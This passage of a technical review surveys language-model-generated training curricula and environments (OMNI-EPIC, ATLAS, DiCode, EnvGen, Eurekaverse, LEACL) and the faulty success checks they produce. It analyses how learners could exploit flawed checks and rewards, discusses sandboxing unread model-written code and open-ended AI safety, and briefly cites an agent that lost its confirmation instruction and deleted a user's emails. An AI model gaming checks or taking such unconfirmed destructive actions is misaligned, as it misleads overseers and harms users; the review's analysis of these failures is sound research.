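Without the record of failed tasks, the model kept proposing tasks like those the robot had already failed, which is good evidence that the record is useful. The numbers are less reliable because each reduced version was run only once, and the full run in the table, in which the robot learned 73% of the tasks it attempted, did better than the median.

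The last row also overstates the effect of asking for learnable tasks. The altered prompt dropped that request, but it also told the model to design rich environments with many different objects and terrains, which the normal prompt doesn't do. Crowded worlds are harder for a beginner, so some of the failures may come from the added instruction.

### What code adds and what the simulator rules out

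Unlike POET, OMNI-EPIC isn't limited to a few kinds of obstacle, because the model can write a different program for each task without anyone adding a new setting to the system. In the run described above, its tasks included dodging balls, jumping over rolling logs, toppling a tower of blocks, setting off a row of dominoes and pressing a button to work a drawbridge.

Code also lets the goal vary independently of the world. Faldor and colleagues describe a scene with a ball and a moving target. One reward function can give the robot points for hitting the target with the ball, and another can penalise it for touching the target while steering the ball around. In POET, by contrast, the goal was always to reach the end of the course.

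Some of this variety came from human-written examples in the prompts. These already included a boat that moves when the robot presses a button and a door that opens with a lever, so the drawbridge is less of an invention than it looks. The examples are a reasonable way to teach the model to write working environments, but they make it hard to tell how far it would have got from the three starting tasks alone.

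This version of OMNI-EPIC still can't create every environment that Python could express. Its programs run in PyBullet, a physics engine that mainly simulates solid bodies, so water and lava become coloured boxes. Like POET, it can't create a world with actual swimming. The robot can push things but can't grasp, carry or stack them, so the prompt rules out tasks that need those skills. The prompt also forbids mazes, and it keeps the model from bringing in other software by forbidding changes to the program's import statements. Faldor and colleagues would eventually like to lift the import restriction and let the model download, modify or write simulators.

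The robot is easier to change. Faldor and colleagues also trained a four-legged robot with eight continuously adjustable controls, and it completed several generated tasks. They had to change the robot and its controls, but not the learning algorithm.

A more serious limit is that OMNI-EPIC trains a separate specialist for every task, so a run produces a collection of networks, each trained on one program. Faldor and colleagues did not test whether a network that had learned to cross one bridge could cross another, and they warn that a change of colour alone might confuse it. They lacked the computing power to train one network on all the tasks, but argue that this should be feasible because DeepMind's AdA showed that a single agent can learn from a large and varied set of tasks. However, AdA's tasks all came from one carefully built system, while OMNI-EPIC's are generated programs, some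 of them faulty.

### Specifying tasks in a formal language

A designer can avoid many of these programming errors by describing tasks in a more restricted form than Python code. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2026) presents ATLAS, which uses no language model and describes each task as a *reward machine*, a small diagram of states joined by arrows. Each arrow is labelled with what has to happen for the task to move to the next state.

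For "go to a ball, then go to a red square", the machine has three states. It starts in u₀ and moves to u₁ when the learner is in front of a ball. It then moves to the final state, u_A, and gives a reward of 1 when the learner is in front of a red square. The learner receives both its view of the world and the machine, so its input always shows which part of the task it has reached. The levels are grids of rooms containing balls, squares, keys and doors in six colours.

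Tasks and levels that are generated separately often don't fit together. A task may call for opening a red door in a level without doors. When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues drew tasks and levels independently at random, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable, and a learner trained on all of them solved almost nothing. ATLAS instead stores pairs with high estimated regret and trains the learner on those. This favours pairs that the learner can solve but hasn't mastered. Eventually, nearly all the stored pairs were solvable.

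The formal structure also makes it easy to produce new tasks from old ones. ATLAS can add or remove a state, or replace "in front of a ball" with another condition, and the result is still a valid task. It can also edit the level by moving objects or adding rooms. If the learner gets halfway through a task, ATLAS can turn the completed part into an easier task, or start a new one from that point. In one experiment, every task-level pair that ATLAS generated from scratch had one room, one object and a single step, so any further complexity had to come from edits. The learner still did about as well as those that had started with varied problems. Editing only the tasks or only the levels worked significantly worse than editing both.

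Unlike OMNI-EPIC, ATLAS trains a single general learner. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tested it on 150 problems they had designed by hand. In one tricky problem, the learner has to carry keys to unlock doors, although keys are not part of the stated task. In another, unlocking the wrong door makes the task impossible. The learners trained with ATLAS's curriculum did far better than the one trained on random pairs.

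Much of that advantage came from finding solvable pairs. When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues restricted each task to objects present in its level, 83.4% of random pairs were solvable. Training on random pairs then caught up, with a success rate of about 91.6% on the hand-designed problems. An elaborate curriculum is therefore most useful when solvable tasks are hard to generate. They are probably hard to generate in free-form code, where a program can be unsolvable for many reasons besides a missing object.

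The drawback of this clarity is a fixed vocabulary. People decided in advance that the world contains four types of object and that a task can refer to being in front of something, carrying it or seeing it next to something else. ATLAS can combine these pieces in a huge number of ways, but it can't add a new type of object, such as a drawbridge. It also doesn't test whether a task is worthwhile, so it could produce long sequences of pointless tasks. Success rates fell by about 35% when the training tasks included alternative routes to completion, and Furelos-Blanco and colleagues leave richer games such as Craftax to future work.

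The two approaches could be combined. Other researchers have translated ordinary language into reward machines, so a language model could propose a task and write it as a reward machine. A program could then check that the level contains everything the task mentions. This would suit a world whose objects are known in advance. If the model is still inventing the world, someone would first have to write code that recognises each new object and event, and that code could contain the same mistakes as OMNI-EPIC's.

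### Running whatever the model writes

OMNI-EPIC runs programs that nobody has read. Claude is prompted to keep its designs harmless to humans and in line with human values, and not to change the import statements, but nothing enforces these instructions. Even without new imports, a Python program can open and overwrite files. The pipeline checks for compile errors and dull tasks, but not for dangerous commands.

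Developers usually run the code in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer with no network connection, no access to other files, and limits on memory and time. This protects against accidents and deliberate misuse. A sandbox is easy to maintain when the generated worlds need only a physics engine, but much harder if the model can download and install software, as Faldor and colleagues envisage. They acknowledge that open-ended systems carry their own safety risks and cite an earlier paper by OMNI-EPIC co-author Jeff Clune and two colleagues.

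That paper is about a problem that a sandbox doesn't solve. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask whether people can steer a system whose purpose is to come up with things they didn't expect. They separate three things that can come apart:

- the *ideal objective*, which is what the designers really want, including that nobody gets hurt
- the *explicit incentives*, which are what the system actually selects for
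- the *agent incentives*, which are what the resulting agents end up pursuing

In conventional machine learning, designers usually train directly for what they want, so someone who wants an accurate classifier trains it for accuracy. In an open-ended system, the link between the goal and the training incentive is looser. OMNI-EPIC is meant to produce capable robots, but its designers write prompts that ask for learnable and interesting tasks. A language model then writes the rewards used to train the robots. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of an open-ended system to someone who regulates an economy rather than someone who designs a product.

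Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the tension between freedom and control with two imaginary societies developing the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they may study and share. The controlled society will probably make slow progress, while the free one may discover new weapons along the way. Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to know the right balance, and they offer few confident recommendations. They also give examples from biology. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, which suggests that people can reshape the products of an open-ended process afterwards. But when people released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, the toads did great ecological damage without solving the pest problem.

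Several of the experiments they propose would suit a system like OMNI-EPIC. One is to run a system for a while, copy it several times, and measure how far the copies diverge when each continues with different random choices. Faldor and colleagues did something close to this when they started all five of their runs from the same three tasks and got noticeably different environments. They present this as a strength because the variety doesn't depend much on the starting point. But it also means that choosing the starting tasks carefully gives little influence over what comes later, which is a concern for someone who wants to control the outcome.

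Another proposed benchmark would test whether a system can avoid bad results during the search, for example by finding as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. A crash in a simulator does no damage, but the benchmark would matter for systems that practise with real machines or whose generated code can affect anything outside the simulation.

A more recent position paper extends the argument to agents built on language models. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should deal with these risks before they deploy open-ended systems widely. Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, which they adopt, an open-ended system always has more surprises to come, so a safety test can't be a one-off. If h(A) is the harm that a product A would cause, and M_t is the observer's knowledge at time t, the estimated risk is

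R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t]

A system may produce many things with an estimated risk below the acceptable limit and later produce one that exceeds it. Sheth and colleagues therefore want testing and guidance to continue for as long as the system runs. They also warn that it may be hard to trace how a result came about, because small early differences can have large effects.

The argument for repeated testing is convincing, but unpredictability alone doesn't make a system dangerous. A program that produced ever stranger obstacle courses could satisfy Hughes and colleagues' definition indefinitely without harming anyone. The danger depends on what the system's products can affect. The incidents that Sheth and colleagues cite fit this view, since they involve agents with access to real accounts and settings. In one, an agent lost an instruction to ask for confirmation and began deleting its user's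 emails.

Faults are also easier to trace in OMNI-EPIC than in many other systems. The archive keeps each task's description and code, and a run can record which earlier tasks were in the prompt when the model proposed each new one. A person who finds a harmful or broken environment can follow it back to its ancestors and check its descendants for the same fault. This works much better for the generated environments, which are readable programs, than for the networks trained in them, whose behaviour can't be read from a file.

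## Building practice levels for a fixed target game

Dreaming in Code (DiCode), by Mitsides and colleagues, uses generated levels to make a single learner better at one existing game, Craftax, whereas the robot in OMNI-EPIC never has to master any particular task. A DiCode level is useful only if practising on it helps the learner play Craftax, however new, learnable or interesting the level is.

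A fixed target also makes the results easier to judge. In OMNI's kitchen, a method could score well by proposing easy tasks. DiCode's learner has to play the same unseen Craftax worlds as the learners it is compared with, so easy practice levels can't raise its score.

### What a level can change

Craftax has nine floors, from an overworld down to a graveyard with a final boss. Its 67 achievements are worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 points each, for a total of 226. Collecting wood is worth 1 point, making iron armour 3, and defeating the boss 8. A learner that keeps dying on the upper floors gets almost no practice on the lower ones, however many episodes it plays.

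Earlier curriculum methods can't do much about this. In Craftax, they choose among random seeds, which determine where things like water, stone and ore appear. A different seed doesn't change the rules or give the player a head start.

A DiCode level is a Python program that produces a new layout in every episode. The language model writes three things in it:

- the starting world, using 15 functions for placing blocks, creatures and equipment
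- changes to the rules, through 12 settings such as how hard monsters hit and how quickly the player gets hungry
- the goal, as a list of Craftax achievements

The model can change the rules only through the 12 settings, so most of its freedom is in the starting world. Craftax's own engine runs every level and records the achievements, so the model can't add a new game mechanic or break the physics, as happened with OMNI-EPIC's solid water. It can still list the wrong achievements as the goal.

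The learner receives ordinary Craftax points in a generated level, except for achievements that its starting equipment already covers. This causes a problem, because the learner could ignore the level's goal and collect easy points for eating and gathering. The language model would then receive a low success rate and treat the level as too hard, when the learner had hardly tried it. To prevent this, DiCode pays a bonus for completing the goal and ends the episode:

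bonus = max(d, 2 × R)

Here R is the learner's average return on the real game in the previous training cycle, and d is a fixed minimum. If the learner averages 30 points in Craftax, the bonus for completing a level's goal is at least 60 points. The bonus grows with the learner's ability, so completing the goal remains the most valuable thing it can do.

### From a parent level to a new one

DiCode's archive is a graph that links each level to the levels derived from it. It starts with four hand-written levels, in which the learner has to collect coal, defeat a zombie, make a wooden pickaxe, or eat, drink and sleep. New levels come from a repeated cycle:

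1. The program picks a parent level from the archive.
2. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025, receives the parent's description and the learner's results on it. It also receives the rules of Craftax and the learner's success rate on each achievement in the real game. It then describes a new level in words.
3. In a second call, the model turns the description into code, following a few examples similar to the parent.
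4. The learner plays the new level briefly, and DiCode discards the program if it crashes.
5. The surviving levels join the training mix.

A level can be a parent only if the learner solves it at least 50% of the time and solves each of its existing children, if any, less than 25% of the time. Once the learner solves a child 25% of the time, the parent becomes ineligible, but the child can't become a parent until the learner solves it 50% of the time. While the child's solve rate is between these thresholds, neither level can have new children, which pushes the search towards other branches.

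The program picks among the eligible levels with probability proportional to their learnability score, p(1 − p). Suppose two levels are eligible and the learner solves them 60% and 90% of the time. Their scores are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the program picks the first with probability 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.09), or about 73%. Because every eligible level has a success rate of at least one half, the level the learner has mastered least is always the most likely to be picked.

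The prompt for the description tells the model to identify one thing holding the learner back in the real game and make one main change to the parent. The model can add a requirement, make the level easier, reduce the goal to an earlier step, or vary the layout if the learner seems to have memorised it. It should also give the learner the equipment a competent player would have by that point, so the learner doesn't spend the episode collecting wood again.

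About 60% of the programs pass the short trial. DiCode requests 12 programs for every 10 places and fills any gaps with archived levels. Unlike OMNI-EPIC, it doesn't try to repair broken code, because Mitsides and colleagues found that the benefit didn't justify the extra computation.

In every training iteration, the learner spends 20% of its practice on the real game. This keeps it from adapting only to the generated levels and provides the success rates for the model's next prompt. In every second iteration, 53% of practice goes to ten new levels and 27% to five archived ones. In the other iterations, the remaining 80% goes to 15 archived levels.

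### Level 112 and its child

In level 112, the learner has to make iron armour and go down to the dungeon, the floor below the overworld. The learner starts with three pieces of iron, three of coal and a stone pickaxe. A crafting table and a furnace are already in place, the ladder is open, and zombies appear at 30% of the usual rate. The learner mainly has to work out how to make the armour and find the ladder.

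After the learner became good at this, the model derived level 143 from it. The learner still has to make the armour and enter the dungeon, but it now starts with five pieces of wood, five of stone and a wooden pickaxe. It has to place the table and furnace itself and find natural deposits of coal and iron. Zombies appear at the usual rate. Some of the original help remains, since the ladder is still open and skeletons appear at half the usual rate.

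The model removed the ore, both workstations, the better pickaxe and much of the protection from monsters all at once, which is a bigger step than the prompt recommends. Losing the pickaxe matters because the learner needs a stone one to mine iron. Still, the example shows how a level can first isolate a skill and then return it to conditions close to normal play.

Later levels add fighting. In level 287, the learner must also kill eight monsters before the ladder opens. Zombies are more common there than in the real game, and skeletons are rarer. Level 532 starts in the dungeon, with two gnome warriors and a gnome archer on the floor below, the Gnomish Mines. The learner can practise fighting gnomes without first surviving the overworld.

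The published code for these two levels contains mistakes. Level 287 lists placing a table and a furnace as already done, although the level has neither, so the learner gets no points for placing them. According to its description, level 532 requires the learner to make an iron sword first, but the goal doesn't include one, so a stone sword is enough. The code also places the gnomes around a fixed coordinate without making sure that the ladder is there. The trial run can't catch any of these mistakes. They seem less harmful than OMNI-EPIC's, since a learner that defeats a gnome with a stone sword has still learned something useful for Craftax.

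### Results in Craftax

Mitsides and colleagues trained learners with each method for 2 billion steps, with eight runs per method, and tested them on 1,024 new worlds. All the methods used the same kind of learner, a network with a memory of recent events. This kind of network had achieved the best known results in Craftax.

| | DiCode | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 48.55 | 41.59 |
| Makes iron armour | 47% | 15% |
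| Enters the Gnomish Mines | 32% | 9% |
| Defeats a gnome warrior | 15% | 0% |
| Defeats a gnome archer | 11% | 0% |
| Makes a diamond sword | 6% | 3% |

DiCode's 2 billion steps include those in generated levels, so its learner took only about 400 million steps in the real game. The learner with the next highest mean return took all 2 billion there. This makes DiCode's 17% advantage more impressive, because the generated levels more than made up for the reduced practice in the real game.

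The baseline with the highest mean return used no curriculum. Three methods that choose among terrain seeds, including Sampling For Learnability, did no better. This suggests that rearranging the terrain does little to help, and it means that DiCode beat fairly weak curricula. Mitsides and colleagues didn't test a hand-written curriculum that could give the learner equipment and start it on lower floors. That test would have shown how much of the gain comes from having a language model design the levels and how much comes from head starts that a person could also have provided.

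The armour probably explains much of the later progress, since a better-protected learner survives longer on the lower floors. But the learner still fails to reach the Gnomish Mines in about two-thirds of its episodes, and it defeats a gnome warrior in only 15%. The Gnomish Mines are only the third of nine floors, though Mitsides and colleagues call both tasks late-game. The mean return is about a fifth of the points available.

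DiCode also took about 32 hours to run, compared with 9 for the learner without a curriculum on the same type of graphics card. Almost half of the 32 hours went on recompiling the training program whenever new levels arrived. Waiting for the language model added only about two hours, because the model writes levels while the learner trains, but the model ran on four more graphics cards. The learner without a curriculum could have trained for about 7 billion steps in 32 hours, so a comparison at equal running time would have been useful, particularly for anyone whose simulator is as fast as Craftax.

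Mitsides and colleagues also report that the average success rate on the training levels stayed near 50% as the levels became more complex. They take this as evidence that the difficulty kept pace with the learner. The result is consistent with that, but DiCode is also more likely to replay levels with success rates near 50%, which pulls the average toward 50%.

### Which parts of DiCode mattered

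Mitsides and colleagues changed one part of the system at a time and trained five learners with each version.

| Version | Mean return |
|---|---|
| Full system, with Qwen3-235B | 48.55 |
| Parents chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Smaller model, 80 billion parameters | 45.88 |
| Smaller model, 30 billion parameters | 44.38 |
| Model sets goals but can't alter the world or rules | 42.82 |
| No feedback (open loop) | 41.12 |

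Choosing parents at random lowered the mean return by only two points, but the learner almost stopped beating the gnomes, defeating a warrior in 0.6% of episodes and an archer in 0.1%. A level like 532 is only useful to a learner that already has several other skills, and random selection may rarely extend the most advanced branches. Either the rule for which levels may be parents or the weighting by p(1 − p) could be responsible, because the comparison doesn't test them separately.

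The goals-only version tests whether telling the learner what to practise is enough, without changing the world. About 80% of DiCode's gain over the plain learner disappeared. Setting iron armour as the goal does little for a learner that rarely finds iron, but it can practise making the armour if it is given the iron.

The smaller models received the same prompts as Qwen3-235B and did progressively worse, so the quality of the designs depends on the model. Newer models might well do better.

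In the open-loop version, Qwen3-235B received the rules of Craftax but no parent level and no information about the learner. Its levels worked no better than no curriculum. The 30-billion-parameter model with feedback scored three points higher than Qwen3-235B without it. This is good evidence for a closed loop, but the test also removed the parent level, so the model couldn't build on earlier levels, and the revised prompt told it to pick a skill at random. A cleaner test would keep the parent and hide only the success rates.

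### Feedback in two earlier systems

Zala, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *EnvGen*, had already tried a closed loop in Crafter, the simpler game that Craftax extends. GPT-4-Turbo filled in a form with settings such as the terrain, the player's starting items and the chance of finding certain objects, instead of writing code. The form limits what a level can contain, but it is much more reliable than code. All 109 environments they checked were within the simulator's limits.

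Training had four cycles and needed only four calls to GPT-4-Turbo. In each cycle, the learner practised for 120,000 steps in four generated levels and another 120,000 in ordinary Crafter. The program then measured its success rate on each of the game's 22 achievements and passed the results to the model, which designed the next four levels. In one run, the learner could rarely collect coal after the first cycle, so the model created a level for practising that. After the last cycle, the learner trained for another million steps in ordinary Crafter.

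The score is based on the success rates during that last stage. If sᵢ is the success rate on achievement i, in per cent, then

score = exp((1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)) − 1

With this formula, raising a success rate from 0% to 1% counts as much as raising it from 49% to 99%. A learner can therefore improve its score a lot by occasionally succeeding at something rare. The table shows results for equal numbers of training steps, and the full system's results are averages over 30 runs.

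| Practice before the last million steps | Score | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Crafter only | 26.4% | 12.1 |
| Generated levels, from easy to hard | 26.8% | 12.7 |
| Generated levels, always the hardest | 26.8% | 12.2 |
| Four generated levels, never updated | 29.9% | 12.6 |
| Generated levels, updated using the learner's results | 32.2% | 12.6 |

Updating the levels raised the score by 2.3 points over leaving them unchanged, but it didn't raise the average reward. The feedback seems to have helped with rare achievements, such as making iron tools, without making the learner better overall. The updated curriculum also had more distinct levels, but variety alone probably doesn't explain the higher score, because the easy-to-hard curriculum used 16 levels and did worse than four fixed ones. Updating the levels 40 times instead of four didn't help, with a score of 30.8%.

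Zala and colleagues also found that the choice of model mattered. A single set of levels from GPT-3.5-Turbo, without updates, led to a score of 21.5%, worse than ordinary practice. Giving the settings obscure names lowered the full system's score to 28.5%, so GPT-4-Turbo had been using general knowledge about what the settings would do. In Heist, a maze game with locked doors, generated levels raised the success rate from 25.9% to 37.7%, though results varied widely between runs. The model created the Heist levels only once, so this experiment didn't test feedback.

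EnvGen's fixed levels were clearly better than none, unlike DiCode's open-loop levels, possibly because Crafter is much shorter than Craftax. A sensible guess about what a beginner needs may be close enough in Crafter, while a skill chosen at random from Craftax's nine floors is likely to be far too hard or already familiar.

*Eurekaverse* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to a four-legged robot learning parkour. The target was the ability to cross unfamiliar obstacle courses rather than one existing game. GPT-4o wrote each practice course as a program that sets the height of the ground on a 12-by-4-metre grid and marks eight points for the robot to reach in order. Slightly more than half of the programs passed a check for whether they ran and avoided obviously impossible heights.

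The system went through five rounds. In each, eight learners trained on separate sets of courses, and the program tested all of them on every course so far. Most of the next round's learners started as copies of the best one, and GPT-4o wrote new variations of the courses that had trained it. GPT-4o had to make a course harder if the learner had reached more than 80% of its points, make it easier if the learner had reached less than 20%, and otherwise change the obstacles but keep the difficulty.

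When GPT-4o made the courses harder each time without being given the learners' results, the learners improved for the first few rounds and then got worse. Training only on the first round's courses or only on the last round's also gave weaker results. The last round's courses had helped an advanced learner but didn't work for a beginner, so the benefit came from the sequence as well as the individual courses.

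Some of the adaptation in Eurekaverse doesn't need a language model. Every course has ten levels of difficulty, and a simple rule moves the robot up or down depending on how many points it reaches. An earlier version also replayed the courses on which the robot had made the most learning progress, but Liang and colleagues removed this after finding that tuning the rule better made it unnecessary.

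All three systems did worse without feedback, although each experiment removed it in a different way. None of the experiments shows how much the model's reading of detailed results helps beyond a simple rule that makes levels harder after success and easier after failure. Eurekaverse's prompt contains almost exactly that rule, so much of the benefit of feedback may not require sophisticated reasoning about the learner.

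### Comparisons with human designers

Liang and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's courses with a set that people had designed for an earlier parkour robot. They tested the learners on 20 new kinds of course, each at ten levels of difficulty. On average over three runs, learners trained with Eurekaverse reached nearly two more of the eight points than those trained on the human-designed courses, and did almost as well as learners trained directly on the test courses.

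The advantage carried over to a real robot. Trained with Eurekaverse, a Unitree Go1, which stands 40 centimetres tall, jumped gaps of up to 75 centimetres and climbed boxes more than 50 centimetres high. The learner trained on the human-designed courses damaged the robot during the ramp test, so the researchers stopped those trials. A full Eurekaverse run took about 24 hours on eight graphics cards and cost around $15 in calls to GPT-4o.

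This experiment compared courses that changed in every round with a small set that stayed the same. It shows that adapting the courses can work better than keeping them fixed, but a person who watched the robot and revised the courses might have done as well as GPT-4o, given much more time.

*An LLM-Driven Framework For Automatic Curriculum Learning To Enhance Generalization* (Orakcı, 2026), a master's thesis, tested a language-model curriculum called ARC in Neural MMO 2, a game in which many agents share one world. Learners trained with ARC achieved a higher average return and needed less practice than those trained with an expert's curriculum or with several automatic methods.

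In another 2026 study, people did slightly better. *LEACL* (Heravi, Ouyang and colleagues) trained a simulated robot arm on household tasks, such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. The arm received a reward only for completing a task. GPT-4o mini first divided the task into subtasks and wrote each one in a formal planning language. It then defined easier and harder versions of each subtask, such as opening a drawer by 25%, 50% or 100%. During training, a conventional curriculum algorithm chose among these versions and handled the feedback, so the language model needed no information about the learner's progress.

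The table shows the success rates, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Open drawer | Bowl on plate | Ketchup in basket | Pot on stove | Mug in microwave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Human-written subtasks, without easier versions | 0% | 12% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Human-written subtasks with frequent rewards | 99% | 71% | 30% | 21% | 0% |
| Human curriculum | 100% | 96% | 86% | 80% | 89% |
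| LEACL | 100% | 91% | 89% | 61% | 76% |

Dividing a task into subtasks helped very little by itself, because even grasping a drawer handle is hard to do by chance. The improvement came mainly from the easier versions. Similarly, in DiCode's goals-only result, naming a sensible goal rarely helped unless the model could also make it easier to reach.

The human curriculum did better on three tasks, and the results on the other two were too close to tell which was better. This is a fairer test of human design than Eurekaverse's, because both curricula used the same algorithm to adapt to the learner. The researchers designed the human curriculum themselves, and although they knew the tasks well, they needed several attempts to get it right. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, didn't revise its designs in this way, and a current model might close the gap.

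All of these systems still needed a good deal of human preparation. Heravi and colleagues had to supply every condition a task could mention, such as whether the gripper is holding an object. To use DiCode in another game, a developer would have to write functions for building levels, choose which rules the model may change and document how the game works. The hand-written example levels seem less important. When Mitsides and colleagues reduced them to bare goals, with no examples of how to change the world, DiCode still achieved a mean return of 47.3 over three runs.

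## Deciding whether the agent has done the task

In Craftax, the game engine records every achievement, so DiCode needs no separate check for whether a learner has made iron armour. When a language model invents a task, such as having a robot score in a moving goal, no engine records whether the robot has succeeded. The task needs a new success check, and usually nobody tests that check before training starts.

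Errors in the check matter because later tasks build on its results. If the check passes a failed attempt, Voyager stores a program that doesn't work, and later programs may call it. In OMNI-EPIC, the same error can mean that the network copied for the next task lacks a skill that task requires. If the check fails a successful attempt, the task proposer may avoid something the learner can do.

### How errors distort the success rate

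Suppose the check passes a share f of failed attempts and misses a share m of successful ones. If the learner's true success rate is p, the program records

recorded success rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

In LMA3, the text-only kitchen from 2023, gpt-3.5-turbo judged 9% of failures to be successes and 9% of successes to be failures (f = m = 0.09). With those error rates, an impossible task appears to have a success rate of 9% and a perfectly mastered one 91%. Both get a learnability score of 0.08, a third of the maximum, although the learner can't improve at either. Recorded successes are least reliable on hard tasks. If the learner really succeeds 5% of the time, the program records 13%, and about two-thirds of the recorded successes are false.

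Learning progress is less sensitive to a constant error rate, because the errors largely cancel out when the program compares two measurements. But the error rate can change during training. If a learner gradually finds a way to fool the check, its recorded success rate rises as if it were improving at the task, and the curriculum assigns the task more often.

### A language model that reads the game state

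Voyager's success check, or critic, is a separate call to GPT-4 that reads a text description of the character's state. With this check, nobody has to write a new test for each task.

Without the critic, Voyager found 73% fewer items, which would mean about 17 instead of 63. Wang and colleagues also removed the interpreter's error messages and, separately, the feedback from the game, and the number of items fell less in both cases. They explain that Voyager needs the critic to decide when to move on and when to try again. However, the experiment removed the critic's advice along with its verdicts, so part of the loss may have come from worse repairs to failed programs. Testing a critic that answered only yes or no would have separated the two effects.

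The critic also made mistakes, once failing to recognise spider string in the inventory as evidence that the character had killed a spider. GPT-4 had to infer the kill from an item, whereas a kill count from the game would have shown it directly.

Voyager's published pseudocode suggests another weakness, because the critic receives the character's state from after the program runs but not from before. If the task is to mine three logs and the character already has five, the critic could approve a program that did nothing, and Voyager would store it. Giving the critic both inventories would be an easy fix.

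The critic's limits are also why Voyager's proposer had to avoid building tasks. The alternative would have been to accept unreliable verdicts on them.

### Success checks written as code

A program can read the position of every object from a physics simulator, so it can test for success directly. OMNI checks its kitchen tasks this way, using a fixed set of conditions such as whether the potato was sliced. In OMNI-EPIC, Claude 3 Opus writes a new success check for every task, in the same response as the rest of the environment.

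The check for whether the robot has done the task is separate from the reward function, which also gives points for partial progress. Faldor and colleagues argue that the robot is less likely to exploit the check because the check doesn't affect training.

This protects against a bad reward as long as the check is good. It doesn't help if the reward and the check contain the same mistake, which is a real risk when one model writes both. In one task from the run with real training, the robot has to push a cube into a circular zone, but the code measures the distance to the zone from the robot instead of from the cube. Both the reward and the success check use this distance, so the robot can pass by driving into the zone without the cube. It also earns 5 extra points for every time step it stays there, and the episode doesn't end when it succeeds, so it can collect a large reward by staying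 in the zone. An almost identical task earlier in the same run measures the distance correctly.

Three other checks from that run have different faults:

- The robot has to push a box against a wall, climb onto the box and jump on top of the wall. The check passes any contact with the wall, so the robot can drive around the box and bump into the side. It earns 10 points every time it makes contact again.
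- The robot has to start a chain reaction in a row of ten dominoes. The check passes as soon as one domino starts to fall, even if the other nine stay standing.
- The robot has to knock over a tower until no block rests on another. The check compares the heights of the highest and lowest blocks and allows a difference of one block, so a stack of two may pass. If a block falls off the platform, the difference becomes too large and the robot fails, even if it has demolished the whole tower.

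To see how well the checks worked overall, Faldor and colleagues showed 50 people videos of the robot with the task descriptions. People's judgements agreed with the code 72.7% of the time. This test is useful because the viewers judged the robot against the description, so they could notice when the code tested for something else.

The result isn't very reassuring. In the run with the four faulty checks, the code passed the robot on 16 of 22 tasks, or 73%. If people also judged 73% of the attempts successful, a check that passed everything would have agreed with them just as often. Two judges who each passed 73% of attempts at random would agree 60% of the time. Faldor and colleagues report only the overall agreement, so readers can't tell whether false passes or false failures were more common, or how often people disagreed with each other.

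### The construction site

Faldor and colleagues also published the code for a task in which the robot cleans up a construction site. The task comes from one of the long runs without training, so no robot attempted it, but the code still shows how a check can fail to match the task description.

According to the description, the site measures 10 by 10 metres and contains five bricks, five pieces of scrap metal and five wooden planks. The robot must pick up each piece and put it in the right one of three bins while avoiding a moving bulldozer and excavator. It may carry only one piece at a time and must return to its starting point within ten minutes.

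The robot can't do this, because none of its six actions lets it grasp anything. Claude 3 Opus suggested the task even though the prompt ruled out picking up and carrying. The code then gives the words in the description much weaker meanings:

- The robot has "picked up" a piece once it touches it.
- A piece that the robot has touched is "placed" once it makes contact with the correct bin. The bins are solid boxes, so nothing can go inside them, and contact with the outside is enough.
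- The robot succeeds if every piece has a "placed" mark and the robot is within a metre of its starting point. The check ignores where the pieces are at that moment.

The marks last until the episode ends. A robot could knock a brick against its bin, push it back to the middle of the site, and still get credit for it. It could also push several pieces at once, since the code doesn't enforce the limit of one.

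The reward encourages this behaviour. The robot earns 1 point for touching each piece and 10 for each piece that reaches its bin, so it can collect 165 points by bumping all 15 into place. Returning to the start then earns it another 100 points. It loses 1 point for every time step it is in contact with a vehicle, but this doesn't affect success. The excavator's path runs through the middle bin, so if the robot touches a piece of scrap metal and leaves it in the way, the excavator could push it against the bin and earn the robot the 10 points.

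Since the robot can't lift anything and the bins have no inside, any pass would be a false positive. If the run had included training, a robot that learned to bump the pieces into the bins would have been recorded in the archive as able to sort and carry debris. The proposer might then have suggested something harder, such as loading a truck.

A developer could find these faults in a few minutes without training a robot, by moving the objects directly and running the check. The table compares the code with the task description.

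| Test | Correct result | Result from the code |
|---|---|---|
| The robot waits until time runs out | Fail | Fail |
| The robot touches a brick and drives away | Not picked up | Picked up |
| The robot pushes a brick against the outside of its bin | Not placed | Placed |
| Every piece gets a "placed" mark, the tester moves them all away, and the robot returns to the start | Fail | Pass |
| The tester runs the episode without calculating rewards | Same result as with rewards | Always fail |

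The last fault arises because only the reward function updates the marks. If someone evaluated a trained robot without calculating its rewards, every attempt would count as a failure, however well the robot did.

A better check would use the current state of the world to test whether each piece is inside its bin and has stopped moving. The task would also have to change to suit this robot. For example, the robot could push the pieces into marked areas on the ground instead of putting them in bins. Fifteen pieces in ten minutes might still be too many, but a pass would show that the robot had done the task.

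### Judging success from images

Some tasks are hard to check with code even in a simulator. Faldor and colleagues mention building a castle and arranging boxes to look like an elephant. Tasks in commercial games are also hard to check with code, because the games usually don't let other programs read the positions of objects. A model that can interpret images could handle both cases.

In 2024, Faldor and colleagues tried this with a vision model, probably GPT-4o, which they list in their settings for the success check. The model received one snapshot per second, the task description and the environment code. It had to describe the images, explain its reasoning and answer yes or no. They also instructed it in the prompt to answer no if the world made the task impossible. A code check doesn't have this protection, and a model that followed the instruction well would have rejected the construction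 site.

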